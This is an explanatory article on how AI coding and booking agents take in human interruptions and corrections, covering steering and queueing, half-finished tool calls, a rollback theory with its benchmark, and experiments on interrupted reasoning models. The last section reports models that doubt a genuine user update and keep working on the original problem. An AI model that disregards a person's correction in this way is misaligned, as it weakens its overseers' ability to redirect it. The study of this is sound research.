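# Correcting AI agents while they work: how fast interruptions take effect and what they do to trust

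## How a person interrupts or redirects a working agent

An AI agent is a system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as repairing a program or booking a trip. Its language model produces text, which the tools turn into actions such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button on a web page. A task can run for minutes or hours, and the person who set it often has reason to step in before it ends, because the agent has made a mistake or new information has arrived. A *correction* is any human message or action during a task that aims to change what the agent does next. An *interruption* is a correction that arrives unrequested while the agent is working, and a *redirection* is an interruption that gives new instructions and lets the task continue.

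How quickly a correction takes effect depends partly on the model and partly on the program around it. The program determines when the model receives the message and what happens to the action in progress. Developers have designed this differently, so the same key can redirect one agent immediately but leave another working on the old request until it finishes.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. To build an agent, developers put the model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model outputs text, one or more tool calls, or both. Each *tool call* specifies one action, such as editing a file.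 The program carries out the calls, adds their results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures, and then requests the contents of the file and its tests. It makes an edit and requests a second test run. The tests pass, and the model finishes with a sentence reporting the fix.

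*Codex App Server*, OpenAI's reference for its coding agent Codex, defines a *turn* as one request and all the work the agent does in response until it next stops. Anthropic's developer guide uses "turn" for a single pass through the agent's loop, which is more clearly called a *step*.

The model takes in text only at the start of each step, so a message that arrives while the model is producing output or a tool is running has no effect until the program includes it in a later call to the model. The program usually does this at the *step boundary*, after the tool results have come in and before the next model call.

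At that moment, the model relies on its *context*, the text that the program sends with each call. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this includes the conversation history, the files and command outputs so far, standing instructions, and saved notes from earlier sessions. A correction is added at the end, and the original request remains earlier in the text. When the context reaches its size limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A correction made early in a long session can therefore disappear, so Anthropic advises people to put lasting rules in a separate file that the program loads every time.

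### The forms a correction can take

Depending on its permission settings, an agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command, which lets a person correct it before it acts. Codex lets the person accept the action once, accept it for the session, decline it or cancel. In Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result of a denied call, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. GitHub lets users of its Copilot command-line agent attach feedback to a refusal to tell the model what to do instead. A refusal corrects the agent without interrupting it, because the agent has already stopped to ask. With *auto-approve* turned on, the agent acts without asking, so the person has to watch it and interrupt to make a correction.

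Agents also pause to ask the user questions. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex has an experimental one that allows one to three short questions. The agent normally pauses between actions, when an answer can still affect what it does next, whereas a user can interrupt at any time, including halfway through a payment.

A person can stop Claude Code by pressing Esc. The equivalent in Codex is the `turn/interrupt` command, which cancels the turn and marks it as interrupted. To redirect the agent without stopping it, the person types a message and presses Enter. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes two keys for this: Enter adds the new instructions to the current turn, and Tab saves them for the next one. Enter uses a second command, `turn/steer`. The request must name the turn it is meant to change, so a message that arrives just after the agent has finished fails instead of being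 applied to different work. The request also cannot change the model, the working directory or the limits on what the agent may touch.

Products differ in which of these behaviours is the default. Replit's programming platform steers by default, according to *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. GitHub's toolkit for developers queues messages by default, and each queued message starts its own turn, according to *Steering and queueing*. But GitHub's command-line agent has no separate queue and treats every message as steering. The code editor Cursor holds queued messages until the turn ends, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, and has a different key combination for immediate delivery.

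Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that user messages would reach a working agent at the next opportunity instead of waiting, so that the agent would act on feedback sooner and spend less time on needless checks. Amp advises people who find this too abrupt to write "When done, then ..." instead of "Now, ...". The timing then depends on how the model interprets the wording, rather than on the software.

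In a *takeover*, the person does some of the steps and then hands the task back or ends it. Coding agents support this loosely. Claude Code and Codex both run a line that begins with an exclamation mark as the person's own command and add the output to the conversation, where the model can use it. People can also edit the files by hand. If a file the model has read changes on disk, Claude Code adds a note to the context. Without that note, the model could keep working from its old copy.

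### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a person asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there for 12 to 15 May. The agent has paid for the flight and is searching a hotel site when an email arrives: the meeting has moved by a week. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The first delay is the time it takes the person to notice a problem. Here the news comes from outside, but the person can catch the agent's own mistakes only if they appear on the screen. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's reference page on Claude Code's controls, the program collapses calls to connected services into a single line, such as "Called slack 3 times", unless the person opens the full transcript. That line would hide a wrong date in one of the calls.

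The agent also keeps working while the person types a correction. In the twenty seconds the traveller takes to type the new dates, the agent finishes the hotel search and starts to open one hotel's page. Pressing the stop key before typing would prevent that, but it would also cancel the search.

Then the program has to deliver the message. OpenClaw, an agent that people reach through messaging channels, by default applies a 500-millisecond "debounce", a short wait that keeps a burst of messages from triggering separate deliveries. The longer wait is for the step boundary. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gives the order of events in one of its runtimes:

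1. The model asks for a batch of tool calls.
2. The program executes that batch.
3. It signals the end of the step.
4. It collects any waiting messages.
5. It appends them to the conversation before the next model call.

Claude Code passes a queued message to the model as soon as the running tool calls finish. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes a similar rule, under which that coding agent picks up the message at the next safe point without interrupting the action in progress.

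So the wait lasts as long as the current batch of calls. Reading a file is almost instant, but a large test run can take many minutes. Claude Code can run read-only calls at the same time, but it runs edits and shell commands one after another, so their running times add up.

According to *Interactive mode*, the current edition of Anthropic's controls page, pressing Ctrl+Enter sends the message at once, without the wait. If the running work can move to the background, it continues there while the model reads the message; otherwise Claude Code interrupts the turn. (Before version 2.1.281, Ctrl+Enter always interrupted the turn.) Work in the background may still follow the old request. For example, a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts with its own context, would keep looking for hotels in the wrong week until it finished or something stopped it.

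When the model is only writing a reply, no tool result is due, so the next boundary may be the end of the reply. *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Codex applied a steered message only after the turn had finished, "more like queueing than inserting". The user had expected the message to enter the response in progress. This is one user's observation of one app, and it conflicts with OpenAI's description of steering as input to the current turn. If the turn was a single long reply, though, the software may have been working correctly.

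Once the message is sent to the model as part of a call, it has been delivered, and what happens next depends on how the model behaves. The model's context still holds the request for 12 to 15 May, the search results for those dates and the page of a hotel with rooms free that week, while only one line gives the new dates. If the model follows the correction, its next tool call is a new search for 19 to 22 May.

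The last step is to repair earlier work. The new search doesn't undo the purchase of the wrong flight, and the hotel's form may still have 15 May as the check-out date. Earlier work that still reflects the request before the correction is called *stale state*. The correction reaches *absorption* only when the agent's actions and the state of its files, forms and messages all match the new request. Claude Code can help with files, because it takes a snapshot before each edit and can restore it. It can't restore an airline's database, and Anthropic says the mechanism doesn't cover actions on remote systems. The most important question for the traveller is now whether the ticket is refundable.

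### What happens to a half-finished tool call

When a tool call stops partway, both the effects it has already had and the conversation's record of it need to be dealt with. The software handles the record much better than the effects.

The record of an interruption matters because the model has no other memory of it. According to *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, a change to the Codex source code by Graika, jif-oai and Traut, Codex used to cancel the turn without recording the cancellation in the history that the model receives. On the next request, the model had no indication that the earlier work had ended early, and it might resume or repeat it, for example by reopening a request to merge code. Codex now inserts a hidden message after each interruption. It instructs the model not to continue the old work unless the user asks, and to check the current state before trying again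 because cancelled commands may have partly run.

The test by Graika and his colleagues starts a command that would sleep for sixty seconds, interrupts it after a tenth of a second, and confirms that the hidden warning appears in the next request to a simulated server. They present the test as one that stops follow-up turns from repeating side effects, but it uses no real model, so it doesn't show whether a model would heed the warning.

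Redirecting Codex avoids the problem. Shi's *Codex source dive agentic loop*, a personal blog post that traces the source code, reports that `turn/steer` adds the message to the active turn and takes it in at a safe boundary without killing the running command. Claude Code also treats interrupting and redirecting differently. Pressing Esc cancels the running call and keeps the work done up to then, while sending a message with Enter lets the call finish.

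AgentScope, a framework (a code library from which developers build their own agents), lets a person stop an agent at any stage of model output or tool execution. Cancelling a running agent unwinds the current step and leaves the context consistent, so the conversation can resume immediately with a new message. If the agent was waiting for a confirmation or an outside tool, AgentScope writes a substitute result for each pending call, marked as interrupted by the user, so that every call in the context has a result. AgentScope guarantees consistency only for the context, so a database write that was halfway through is left partly done.

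Strands Agents uses the word "interrupt" differently, to mean a pause that the developer's code raises before or during a tool call to get a human answer. The agent stops its loop, the person responds, and the paused tool or check runs again from the beginning with that answer. A booking tool that reserves a seat before asking for confirmation might therefore reserve a second seat on resuming. In the Python version, tools that were running alongside the paused one still execute. To make every tool wait, a developer can raise the pause before the whole batch.

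None of the four reverses what an interrupted tool has already done outside the conversation. If the traveller presses Esc while the agent is paying for the hotel, the agent stops quickly, but the traveller doesn't know whether the hotel has charged the card.

### Three meanings of "fast"

People who ask how fast an agent responds to a correction may have any of three quantities in mind.

*Time to halt* is the interval between the stop command and the end of the agent's activity. The software's share of that time can be short for a cancellation. For example, the Codex code sets a timeout of 100 milliseconds for a graceful interruption, though this setting doesn't measure how long every process on the machine takes to end.

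*Actions to compliance* is the number of tool calls the agent makes before it follows the new request. The step boundary sets the minimum, because a redirection has to wait for the current batch to finish, and any further calls depend on the model's behaviour. Counting actions instead of seconds prevents a slow website from making the agent seem slower to comply.

*Work lost*, or adaptation cost, is the finished work that the correction makes useless plus the effort of undoing its effects.

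In the Lisbon booking, if the traveller presses Esc on reading the email, the agent halts within about a second and makes no further calls under the old plan. If the traveller types a message instead, the agent doesn't halt, but completes the search and the page load and then turns to the new dates. Stopping does better on time to halt and on actions to compliance. The two methods are almost level on work lost, because the costly item is a flight that the agent bought before the email came, and stopping the agent can't undo that purchase.

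If the email arrives during the hotel payment, the ranking can change. A redirection lets the payment finish, which leaves a known booking to cancel. A stop may leave nobody sure whether a booking exists, so the agent must first find out. Stopping can still be the better choice, since some payments cannot be cancelled and a stop might come in time. But a system tuned for the shortest time to halt can do worse on the other two measures, and readers learn little from a claim that an agent "responds instantly" unless they know which measure it refers to.

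### Trust that people state and trust that they act on

Corrections also affect a person's trust in the agent, and "trust" can mean different things. *Stated trust* is what people report in a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how much they let the agent do, as shown by which actions they approve in advance, how long they leave it unwatched, and whether they check the result.

A person's reliance on an agent can be higher or lower than their trust in it. Someone with a deadline may switch on auto-approve for an agent they would rate poorly, while someone who rates an agent highly may still inspect every payment because a mistake would be expensive. In Strands Agents' sample code for deleting files, the person can answer "y" for yes or "t" for trust, and after a "t" the agent stops asking about deletions. The stored "t" records reliance, but the person may have chosen it out of confidence in the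 agent or irritation at repeated questions.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. A person who interrupts often may distrust the agent, or may have given it wide freedom because interrupting is easy. Counts of interruptions can also be unreliable. Vaughan (2026), in *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0*, reports that Codex lets users attach their own scripts to events such as the end of a turn, but that until the release of 26 August 2026 the end-of-turn script did not run when a person cancelled. Logs made with that script would have missed the interrupted turns.

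## Theory: why undoing finished work sets the cost of a correction

The traveller in the Lisbon example could redirect the agent within seconds, but the agent had already bought a ticket for the wrong week. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) builds a theory around cases like this, arguing that the cost of a correction depends mainly on what the agent has already done to the world and whether anyone can undo it. The paper points out that better planning does not let an agent reverse an action such as sending an email.

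The theory starts from a complaint about how developers build agents. The user submits a request, the agent works alone, and the user regains control only at the end. A user who changes their mind must either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt the agent and lose all progress. The complaint is out of date for Codex and Claude Code, which accept new instructions in the middle of a turn. But accepting an instruction doesn't settle which finished work the agent should keep, and the theory is about that choice.

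### What an agent can take back

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its *epistemic state*, which is everything in its context, and the *world state*, which is what its actions have changed outside, such as files, bookings and sent messages. The program can always reset the epistemic state by cutting the context back to an earlier step, but whether it can reset the world state depends on which actions the agent took.

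However, resetting the context removes useful findings along with the mistaken plan. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state but lets it keep a lesson about what went wrong. The agent's context also has to match the state of the world. If the program cuts the context back to before a purchase but the purchase still stands, the agent may buy again. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, therefore requires local files, remote systems and the agent's context to be consistent. Zhai and colleagues give their planner the current world state after each rollback, which works as long as the program can read that state in full.

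They then sort every action into one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | One inverse action, usually cheap |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Always above zero |
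| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

The paper's wording and examples make clear that its "idempotent" class means actions that only read. The label is confusing because "idempotent" normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, and the paper's formula defines it that way. Setting a form's check-out date to 15 May, for example, fits the formula even though it changes the form.

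The idea of compensation comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, to avoid locking records for hours, and pairing each with a compensating transaction that can undo it. In the paper's airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. The cancellation undoes the booking without returning the database to its earlier state.

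Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on this earlier work. They claim as new that they apply it to agents' actions and argue that these classes determine how well an agent can adapt. *SagaLLM* (2025) used compensating transactions in planning by language models a year earlier, though to recover from failed operations rather than to handle users changing their minds.

An action's class also depends on where the agent runs. Deleting a file is reversible on a computer with backups and irreversible on one without. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which uses five classes, treats reversibility as a declared recovery contract that depends on the backups and recovery commands each deployment supplies. It also warns that a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. For example, if an agent sends a patient's test results to the wrong address, a follow-up email counts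 as compensation but does little for the patient.

From the four classes, Zhai and colleagues derive a *reversibility ratio* for a task $T$:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available for the task}}$$

If an agent has eight tools and six of them only read or edit drafts, the ratio is 0.75. Developers can calculate it before the agent starts, and a low ratio is supposed to mean that the task will take a lot of work to correct.

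### Where to roll back

Suppose a correction arrives after step $n$. The agent chooses an earlier step $k$ to return to, undoes the effects of everything after it, and continues from there under the new request. Zhai and colleagues write the adaptation cost of that choice as the cost of compensation plus the cost of the discarded steps:

$$\text{AdaptCost} = C_{\text{comp}} + C_{\text{waste}}$$

The cost of carrying out the new plan isn't included.

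The proposed rule for choosing $k$ is called *Earliest-Conflict Rollback*. The program goes through only the finished actions that are compensable or irreversible, starting with the earliest, and asks a language model whether each one still fits the corrected request. At the first one that doesn't, it stops and rolls back to the step just before it.

The proof that this is the cheapest choice needs three assumptions:

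1. The work up to a given step is compatible with the new request exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it is.
2. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Going back further never reduces the cost of discarded work.

Call the earliest conflicting step $i$. By the first assumption, the agent can't return to step $i$ or any later step, because the conflicting action would then be part of the work it keeps. It can return to any point from 0 to $i-1$. By the other two assumptions, the total cost never falls as the agent goes further back, so $i-1$ is at least as cheap as any other permitted point. (Zhai and colleagues say it is the only cheapest point. For that, the cost would have to rise with every extra step, which is slightly more than they assume.)

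In an invented example, an agent organising a meeting takes ten steps. It reserves a hotel at step 6 and sends an invitation at step 9, and the other eight steps are searches and drafts. Then the date changes. Cancelling the hotel costs 3 units and correcting the invitation costs 2. Each discarded step costs 1, and undoing a draft costs nothing.

| Choice | Compensation | Discarded steps | Total |
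|---|---|---|---|
| Return to step 8 | 2 | 2 | 4, with the wrong hotel booking still in place |
| Return to step 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Restart from the beginning | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Repair only steps 6 and 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The rule selects step 5. Every choice that meets the new request requires the same 5 units of compensation, so the saving over a restart comes entirely from the finished work the agent keeps.

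Repairing only steps 6 and 9 takes even less work, provided that steps 7, 8 and 10 remain valid. The theorem doesn't cover this choice, because the agent doesn't return to a single point. Zhai and colleagues have shown only that their rule, which they call "structurally optimal", picks the best rollback point.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) modelled a form of selective repair in databases, cancelling one transaction while leaving intact the later ones that had used its results. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that have acted on a faulty memory. The method builds a graph of which actions depended on the memory, then replays only the affected ones that matter to the answer. This works only if the program can identify the dependencies. If step 10 of the example booked a taxi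 to the old hotel, repairing only steps 6 and 9 would leave the taxi going to the wrong place. Rolling back to step 5 avoids the problem by discarding everything after the conflict.

Like *plan repair*, an older branch of AI research, the theory also aims to keep the valid part of an existing plan. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) found that adapting an old plan preserved more of it than planning again from scratch, and could also be quicker. Zhai and colleagues distinguish their work from plan repair, which they say deals with fixed goals in a changing environment, but Fox and colleagues explicitly include changed goals. *Plan Commitment*, by Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), is even closer to the meeting example. Its planner tries to keep the resources booked in the original plan, since undoing commitments to others can be costly.

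Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, found no provable efficiency gain from reusing a plan, and showed that modifying a plan while keeping as much of it as possible can be strictly harder than planning from scratch. This is a reason to accept the simpler rule even when it costs 10 units and a selective repair would cost 7.

### Where the argument is weak

Zhai and colleagues define a compensable action as one without an exact inverse and assume that the remedy always costs something. Their central result, that conflicting compensable actions impose a cost no algorithm can avoid, follows from these definitions. It is still useful because it directs developers to the tools, where they can add a cancellation function, make actions reversible by default, or move irreversible steps to the end. In the Lisbon booking, an agent that held the flight and the hotel without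 paying for either would have had little to undo when the email arrived.

A more serious gap in the rollback rule is that its scan skips reversible actions, so it can miss stale state. For example, if the meeting agent wrote the old date into a draft agenda at step 3, the draft conflicts with the correction, but the agent returns only to step 5 and leaves the draft in place. If no compensable or irreversible action conflicts with the correction, the agent undoes nothing. The first assumption excludes such cases, and Zhai and colleagues defend it as a reasonable approximation because the model can redo its reasoning from the remaining context. The model may detect the old date, but the rule doesn't require it to check.

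After choosing the rollback point, the program undoes too much because it compensates for every later compensable action, including those that still fit the request. If the agent had bought train tickets in step 7 that were also valid for the new date, it would cancel them for a fee and perhaps buy them again.

The published algorithm also undoes actions in the order the agent took them, but Garcia-Molina and Salem run their compensations in reverse, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the same last-in, first-out order. The order matters when one action builds on another. For example, an agent that created a folder and then saved a file in it should delete the file before the folder. Developers could easily fix the order, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

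The theorem does not fit irreversible actions well. In the proof, the agent can return to the step before a settled payment, but the program can only cut the context back to that step and cannot reverse the payment.

The rule also relies on the language model to recognise conflicts. If the model wrongly approves the hotel in the example, the agent returns to step 8 and the adaptation cost falls from 10 units to 4, so the mistake looks like an improvement when judged by that measure alone.

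A corollary in the paper uses the reversibility ratio to derive a lower bound of $(1-\rho(T)) \cdot n$ on the expected number of unavoidable-cost actions in $n$ steps. This treats the share of tools available as if it were the share of actions taken. Suppose one of an agent's four tools sends email and the rest only read. The lower bound is then 2.5 unavoidable-cost actions in ten steps, but the agent might search nine times and send one email. Even that email needs no correction unless it conflicts with the new request.

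The paper's experiment contradicts the corollary. In a run with a ratio of 0.25, the agent had taken eight idempotent or reversible steps and one compensable step when the correction arrived. Under the corollary, at least 6.75 of those nine steps should have been costly.

### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a benchmark they built with simulated tools. It has three tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The first compensable action comes at step 9. Immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the software sends a correction that contradicts it. In one run, the agent has just sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue.

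The main experiment consisted of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024. A separate DeepSeek model scored each result from 1 to 5, based on the agent's account of the outcome, the emails it had actually sent, and the bookings and payments it had actually made. The main comparison covers four ways of responding to the correction and an ideal case in which the agent knew about the change from the start, with 144 runs for each of the five.

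| Response to the correction | Quality (1–5) | Steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from the start | 3.79 | 0.00 | 77.1 |
| Restart from the beginning | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Earliest-Conflict Rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Add the correction and continue | 2.78 | 0.00 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0.00 | 110.0 |

In the main result, the rule matches the quality of a restart while discarding about a fifteenth as many steps. A modest loss of quality is still possible, because in a slightly larger pool of runs the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.27 points below restarting to 0.05 above it. Restarting also scored higher on four of the five types of correction, with the largest gap (3.46 against 2.94) when the user cancelled a requirement.

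The difference in discarded steps comes largely from the benchmark's design. The correction always contradicts the action the agent has just taken, so the rule discards about one step, while a restart discards all the preparation before that action. The number for restarting may also be too high, because in the paper's case study a restart discards nine steps taken before the correction, but the recorded waste is 17.

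In a second test, Zhai and colleagues varied when corrections arrived. They replaced the language model with a deterministic program, since the depth of a rollback depends only on the algorithm. Corrections that arrived before any compensable or irreversible action caused no waste under either method. When they arrived after all such actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps on average and restarting discarded 7.67. Late corrections caused more waste under both methods, as the theory predicts, but the rule's advantage was much smaller than in the main experiment.

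The rule discarded fewer steps than restarting did, but it used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), averaging 136,800 per run compared with 116,600. These totals include the scoring model and the compatibility checks. Continuing without any rollback used almost exactly as many tokens as the rule, so the rollback itself probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, an agent that keeps its earlier work sends a longer context to the model at every later step. Someone who pays by the token might prefer to restart, as long as the discarded work has no effects outside the computer.

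For a developer, the more useful comparison is with simply continuing, because that is roughly what an agent does when the program adds a message to its context. Here the benefit of the rule depends on the type of correction:

| Type of correction | Rollback rule | Add the correction and continue |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (a new requirement) | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| Restrictive (a tighter limit) | 2.72 | 1.92 |
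| Substitutive (one requirement replaces another) | 2.93 | 2.72 |
| Cancellation (a requirement is dropped) | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| Priority shift (a new order of work) | 3.11 | 2.93 |

The rule did not help with additive corrections, such as a request to send an extra invitation, which makes sense if the earlier invitations remain valid. It helped most with restrictive corrections, such as a new budget limit that earlier spending had already exceeded.

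Even the average gain over simply continuing is uncertain, because the paper's results are inconsistent. The rule tied with continuing at reversibility ratios of 1.00 and 0.25, lost at 0.50 (2.84 against 2.96) and won only at 0.75 (3.06 against 2.78). Continuing scored 2.78 overall in the main results, but that is the lowest of its four scores in this breakdown (3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92), so it can't be their average unless practically every run had a ratio of 0.75. The breakdown and the main results therefore seem to come from different sets of runs, or one of them contains an error.

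The benefit also shrank with other models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, with 60 runs per method, the rule scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the correction (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48 and continuing 1.88. Zhai and colleagues explain that the rule works only if the agent can plan coherently after a rollback. On GPT-4o-mini, the rule scored only 0.03 points higher than continuing.

Simulated tools can't show how often a real hotel refuses a cancellation or a web form keeps an old date, so other researchers have measured recovery on live websites. The theory also doesn't cover what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, a question with its own literature. Few systems could apply the rule today. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

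## Experiments on models interrupted while they reason

How much a rollback helped on StreamBench depended on whether the model could then work coherently under the new request. Researchers have studied that ability separately in *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working in a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. Writing a trace can take long enough that the user has reason to interrupt. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, needed more than six minutes on average for each programming problem described below.

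For *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning models partway through their reasoning traces. The models worked on mathematics and programming problems without tools, so slow delivery and bookings that nobody can cancel did not affect the results, which depend only on what the models did with the message.

### Cutting a trace and continuing from it

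The experimenters first let a model solve each problem undisturbed and recorded the whole trace. They then cut the trace after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its tokens, inserted a message, and had the same model continue from there. They scored the final answer and counted the tokens the model produced after the cut.

The math problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder problems) and AIME (an American competition for strong students). The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which have 8, 20 and 24 billion parameters respectively, a rough measure of a model's size. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could edit the trace while the model was still working.

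A cut at a fixed percentage can fall in the middle of a sentence. When Wu and colleagues moved the cuts to the ends of paragraphs for Qwen3-8B, the results followed the same pattern.

### Stop and answer now

To stop a model, the researchers closed its reasoning section at the point of interruption, so that whatever it wrote next counted as its answer. In a stricter version, they also began the answer for it by opening the box for a mathematical result or the code block for a program.

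Accuracy generally rose when the models were stopped later, so partial reasoning was useful. On AIME, most of the accuracy that the three main models lost by being stopped was on problems of medium difficulty. Stopping them made almost no difference on problems with the shortest reasoning traces, and little on those with the longest, which they often got wrong anyway.

Stopping a model later doesn't always improve its answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, stopped models at random points and generated eight answers from each point. The share of correct answers sometimes fell at later points by more than the researchers' model of random variation predicted.

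The typical failure after a stop is *reasoning leakage*, in which the model keeps reasoning in its answer. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, early stops produced answers up to ten times as long as those given after a full reasoning trace. Opening the code block in advance made little difference, because the models reasoned in code comments. In a program for finding essential roads on a map, one model interrupted its code with a long argument in the comments about what makes a road essential, including the line "So I'm stuck again."

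On mathematics problems, starting the answer for the model usually shortened the output but made it less accurate. When forced to answer a question about three people's ages, the small Qwen3-1.7B gave 12, then worked through the ages step by step and gave 24.

A user who presses stop may therefore still wait a long time for an answer after the visible reasoning ends. The extra tokens also cost money, and Wu and colleagues point out that charts of accuracy against reasoning length leave them out. In an audit of five models, Nguyen and colleagues also found that reasoning continued after forced stops, and that some of the correct answers had weaker reasoning behind them.

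### Hurry up

A request for speed lets the model keep reasoning. Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence in the model's own voice to say that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and to promise it "without delay". Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after that, while the length of Magistral's output changed little. When the request came at the 90% point, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens to discuss the request.

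Accuracy held up on GSM8K and MATH-500 but fell by up to 30% on the harder tasks. The main cause was what the paper calls *panic*, in which a model abandons its reasoning almost immediately. In one example, GPT-OSS was calculating the chance that a lottery player who had won a prize had won the grand prize. It had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize. After being asked to speed up, it ended its reasoning and set up the correct division, but wrote the result as 1/105 instead of 1/115. More checking might have caught the error.

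The researchers counted a case as panic if the model closed its reasoning after using less than 1% of the context it had left. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rates of the main models:

| Point of the request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic on AIME | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Panic on LiveCodeBench | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

On AIME, the model was most likely to give up early in the trace, when it had the most work left. The rates barely changed when the researchers varied the 1% threshold between 0.5 and 2%, and their own reading of 50 cases agreed with the label 90% of the time. The wording of the request is a bigger concern than the threshold, because a model that has just "promised" an answer without delay is arguably complying when it stops at once.

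The paper gives two percentages for how much of the damage comes from panic, both well over half in the cases they describe. A figure caption attributes over 90% of *new errors* to panic for requests at the 30% point, while the main text attributes up to 80% of the *performance loss* to it. These could be different quantities, since an interruption can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which reduces the net loss without reducing the number of new errors. But the text cites the same figure for its 80%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

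GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often here than the smaller 20B version, in 52.8% of cases compared with 30.7%. Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME at the 30% point also rose, from 3.8% to 13.1%, with Chain of Draft, a method that prompts a model to keep its working short.

### The problem has changed

To test corrections, Wu and colleagues started with problems whose answers were known. They had GPT-5 alter each problem, gave the altered version to the model being tested, and restored the original through an update partway through its reasoning. They checked every pair by hand. In one altered problem, the task is to find the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and changes the goal to the largest perimeter. The answer goes from 22 to 31, and the model can reuse little of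 its earlier working.

A model that had memorised the benchmark could produce the original answer without reading the update. To check for this, the researchers also ran the altered problems without the update, and the models almost never gave the original answers.

Late updates reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The paper attributes roughly 80% of the errors at the 30% point to *self-doubt*, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and keeps working on the original problem. GPT-5 classified these cases, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

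In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to $y$, which allows $y+1$ scores. The update gives the range as 1 to $y$, which allows only $y$. Qwen3, Magistral and GPT-OSS all had a standing instruction to expect updates and use them, but the model in this example reread the problem statement, found the 0 still there, and wavered between the two ranges.

The remedy was to surround the update with a short text, again in the model's voice, saying that an update had come from the user, that the model had verified this, and that it would now revise its reasoning. With this text, the model adopted the range from 1 to $y$ and recognised that its earlier analysis had to change. A reworded version worked about as well.

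The added text removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 for the three main models. It only reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile on programming. Model size also mattered, as Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its original accuracy even on the two easier sets.

Some doubt about inserted text is useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models express doubt much more often just after someone tampers with their reasoning, and that the rate returns to its usual level within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that reached the correct answer. The text Wu and colleagues added contains no real verification, so it might make a false update as convincing as a true one. A product that used this text would have to check independently that the message came from the user.

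### What an update costs and where to put it

With the added text, handling an update usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of the tokens it needed without an update, and its accuracy stayed level however late the update came. Restarting at the 90% point would take about 190%, the 90% already used plus a full new attempt.

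Restarting used fewer tokens on StreamBench, probably because its token counts include the context resent at every step, whereas Wu and colleagues count only generated tokens. They found a token saving, but accuracy on AIME fell as updates came later. Someone who needs the right answer to a hard problem may do better to restart with the corrected request.

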